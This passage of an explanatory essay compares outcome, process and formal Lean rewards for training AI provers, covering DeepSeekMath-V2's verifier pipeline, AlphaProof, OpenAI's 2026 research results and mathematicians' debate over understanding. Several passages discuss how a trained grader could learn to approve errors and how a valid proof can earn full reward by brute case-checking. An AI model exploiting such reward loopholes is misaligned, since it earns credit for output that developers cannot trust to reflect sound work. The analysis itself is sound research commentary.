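The researchers tried to keep it ahead by retraining it on the generator's new proofs. At first, people labelled these proofs with the help of the verifier's analyses. Later, a program did the labelling:

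1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and the majority decides whether the fault is genuine.
3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault holds up, it gets 1. The program discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

In this procedure, a few analyses that find a genuine fault can overrule many that miss it, unlike in a majority vote among graders, which did little to improve the judges in earlier experiments. If one analysis has a 10% chance of noticing a subtle error, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 independent analyses will notice it. Repetition can't help with a type of error that the verifier never recognises. The automatic procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and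 the researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

### Contest results and the missing control

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025, using a large search for each problem. It solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts graded these proofs. The results were strong for 2025, although research-level results have since surpassed them.

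The search began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. In every round, the program paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses and had the model write a revised proof for each pair, producing 512 new proofs. The search ran for up to 16 rounds and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. A good verifier would improve such a search even if it were never used as a reward, so the contest scores don't show how much the training contributed.

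The researchers also tested single attempts on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics tested. But DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and the model had been trained to score well with that verifier.

The paper compares DeepSeekMath-V2 only with other companies' models, which differ in much more than their rewards. It doesn't include a control in which the same starting model is trained for equally long on final-answer rewards and experts then grade its proofs. The closest it comes is a remark that the earlier DeepSeek model that wrote the first proofs tended to write short, error-prone ones, but that model had not been trained to prove theorems. The paper therefore shows that grading whole solutions can produce a very good prover, but not how much worse a final-answer reward would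 have done.

The grading instructions also don't mention concepts. The criteria are whether the proof is complete and whether every step is correct and clear, so a long check of cases can earn full marks. A proof that cites a result from a paper must also prove that result, which discourages a model from relying on a half-remembered theorem.

### When a program checks every line

A developer can avoid a fallible grader by having the model write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, in which a program checks that each step follows logically. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to find proofs by training in Lean. AlphaProof reached silver-medal level on the 2024 IMO problems. Seed-Prover, which also writes formal proofs, solved five of the six problems in 2025.

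In the simplest version, the model earns 1 if Lean accepts the complete proof and 0 otherwise. This is a process reward as defined here, because one invalid line anywhere makes the reward 0, though it resembles an outcome reward in giving a single verdict at the end. The sign-error solution to the roots problem earns the full outcome reward, but Lean would reject its line r + s = −6.

The contrast between outcome and process reward is therefore much narrower for formal proofs. The success rate of unsound reasoning, b in the theorem of Wen and colleagues, is practically zero, so training favours valid proofs as long as the model sometimes finds one. The reward is still as coarse as one for a final answer, though, because a proof with forty good lines and one bad one earns nothing.

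Lean checks only the formal text. The model may reason in ordinary language first, and the reward doesn't require that reasoning to make sense. Someone also has to translate the problem into Lean correctly. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a careless translation can change what the model has to prove.

Formal proofs were also hard to produce. Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that the work was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently.

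A valid formal proof need not contain the idea that explains the result. Take the claim that n² + n is even for every whole number n from 0 to 19. In Lean, one line is enough:

`example : ∀ n : Fin 20, (n.val * n.val + n.val) % 2 = 0 := by decide`

The word `decide` tells Lean to work through the cases. This proves the result but doesn't show why it holds. A better proof factors n² + n into n(n + 1), which is even because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. Both proofs would earn a reward of 1. If the claim covered every whole number, Lean could not check every case, and the model would need a general argument. As with final answers, the choice of problem determines whether the reward favours proofs that use the underlying idea.

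### Research results from models with undisclosed rewards

During 2026, AI systems moved from competition problems to open research problems, where grading is harder. In February, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that the company initially thought its proof for the second problem was probably correct, but accepted after outside analysis that it was wrong. A developer's own experts can evidently miss errors in a proof, so a grader trained on expert scores could learn to approve similar mistakes.

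By August, OpenAI was adding formal proofs. Its model first found the arguments for the results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and later formalised each one in Lean. The company followed the same order with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. On 8 September, it announced a proof that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid initially at rest to unbounded speeds in a finite time. The proof settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

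According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most results came from one prompt to a single agent.

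About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and someone still has to check the written arguments for the rest. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that Lean would have caught. The error invalidated one manuscript and the construction that two others relied on.

OpenAI has disclosed little that connects these successes to a type of reward. Its Navier–Stokes account describes the agents, their tools and the number of tokens they used, but not how OpenAI rewarded the model in training. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI described the model behind an earlier result, from May, as a general-purpose one that was not trained specifically for mathematics or built to search through proof strategies. That description would fit a model trained on final answers,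 on graded proofs, or on both.

For the October release, OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, according to Leech and colleagues. No public description of the rewards seems to have appeared by December 2026. The formal proofs don't show how the model was rewarded either, since a company can use Lean to check finished work without using it in training.

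These results therefore can't be credited to either kind of reward. They would be strong evidence against the critics of answer-only training if OpenAI used only final answers, but would support the critics' remedy if it used proof graders or Lean. The details may come out later. Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish AlphaProof's methods in a journal, according to Scientific American.

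The results are still evidence of what models can now do, whatever the reward. An open problem has no published solution to remember, so the kind of recall found in the Qwen experiments can't explain hundreds of solutions. Recall of a method is harder to exclude. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related equations, and Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to theirs. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. The company considered it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

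Pattern reuse in a broader sense may explain some of the successes. Scientific American describes one AI proof that combined methods people had already tried and got a little more out of them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects more supposedly hard problems to turn out to have easy solutions. But choosing which known methods to combine is a form of concept use, and human mathematicians work this way too. Other proofs may do more than combine known methods, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits the October papers with "clever new ideas" that mathematicians have yet to understand.

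### Solved problems as a proxy for understanding

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because the solution usually brought new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught. They fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false results will damage this process.

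Their argument resembles the case against outcome rewards, with the solved problem in place of the final answer. But they care about whether people come to understand the mathematics, and a process reward for valid steps would not address that, since both proofs about n² + n are valid but only one explains the result.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) argues that mathematicians differ in whether they solve problems to gain understanding or seek understanding to solve problems. He does not want to suggest that those whose goal is to solve problems have the wrong attitude.

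Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, objects more strongly in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have not fully understood. On this view, machine-generated proofs that pass a formal check add to what mathematicians can use.

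That may be true of using a theorem as a tool, but not of using the ideas in its proof. Aaronson expects that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the October papers once they understood them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion".

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich who wrote the other response in Proofs and Prompts, agrees with the medallists about what mathematics is for, but thinks they should also have criticised their own institutions. Universities and journals have long judged mathematicians by how many papers and results they produce, and Doğan finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them.
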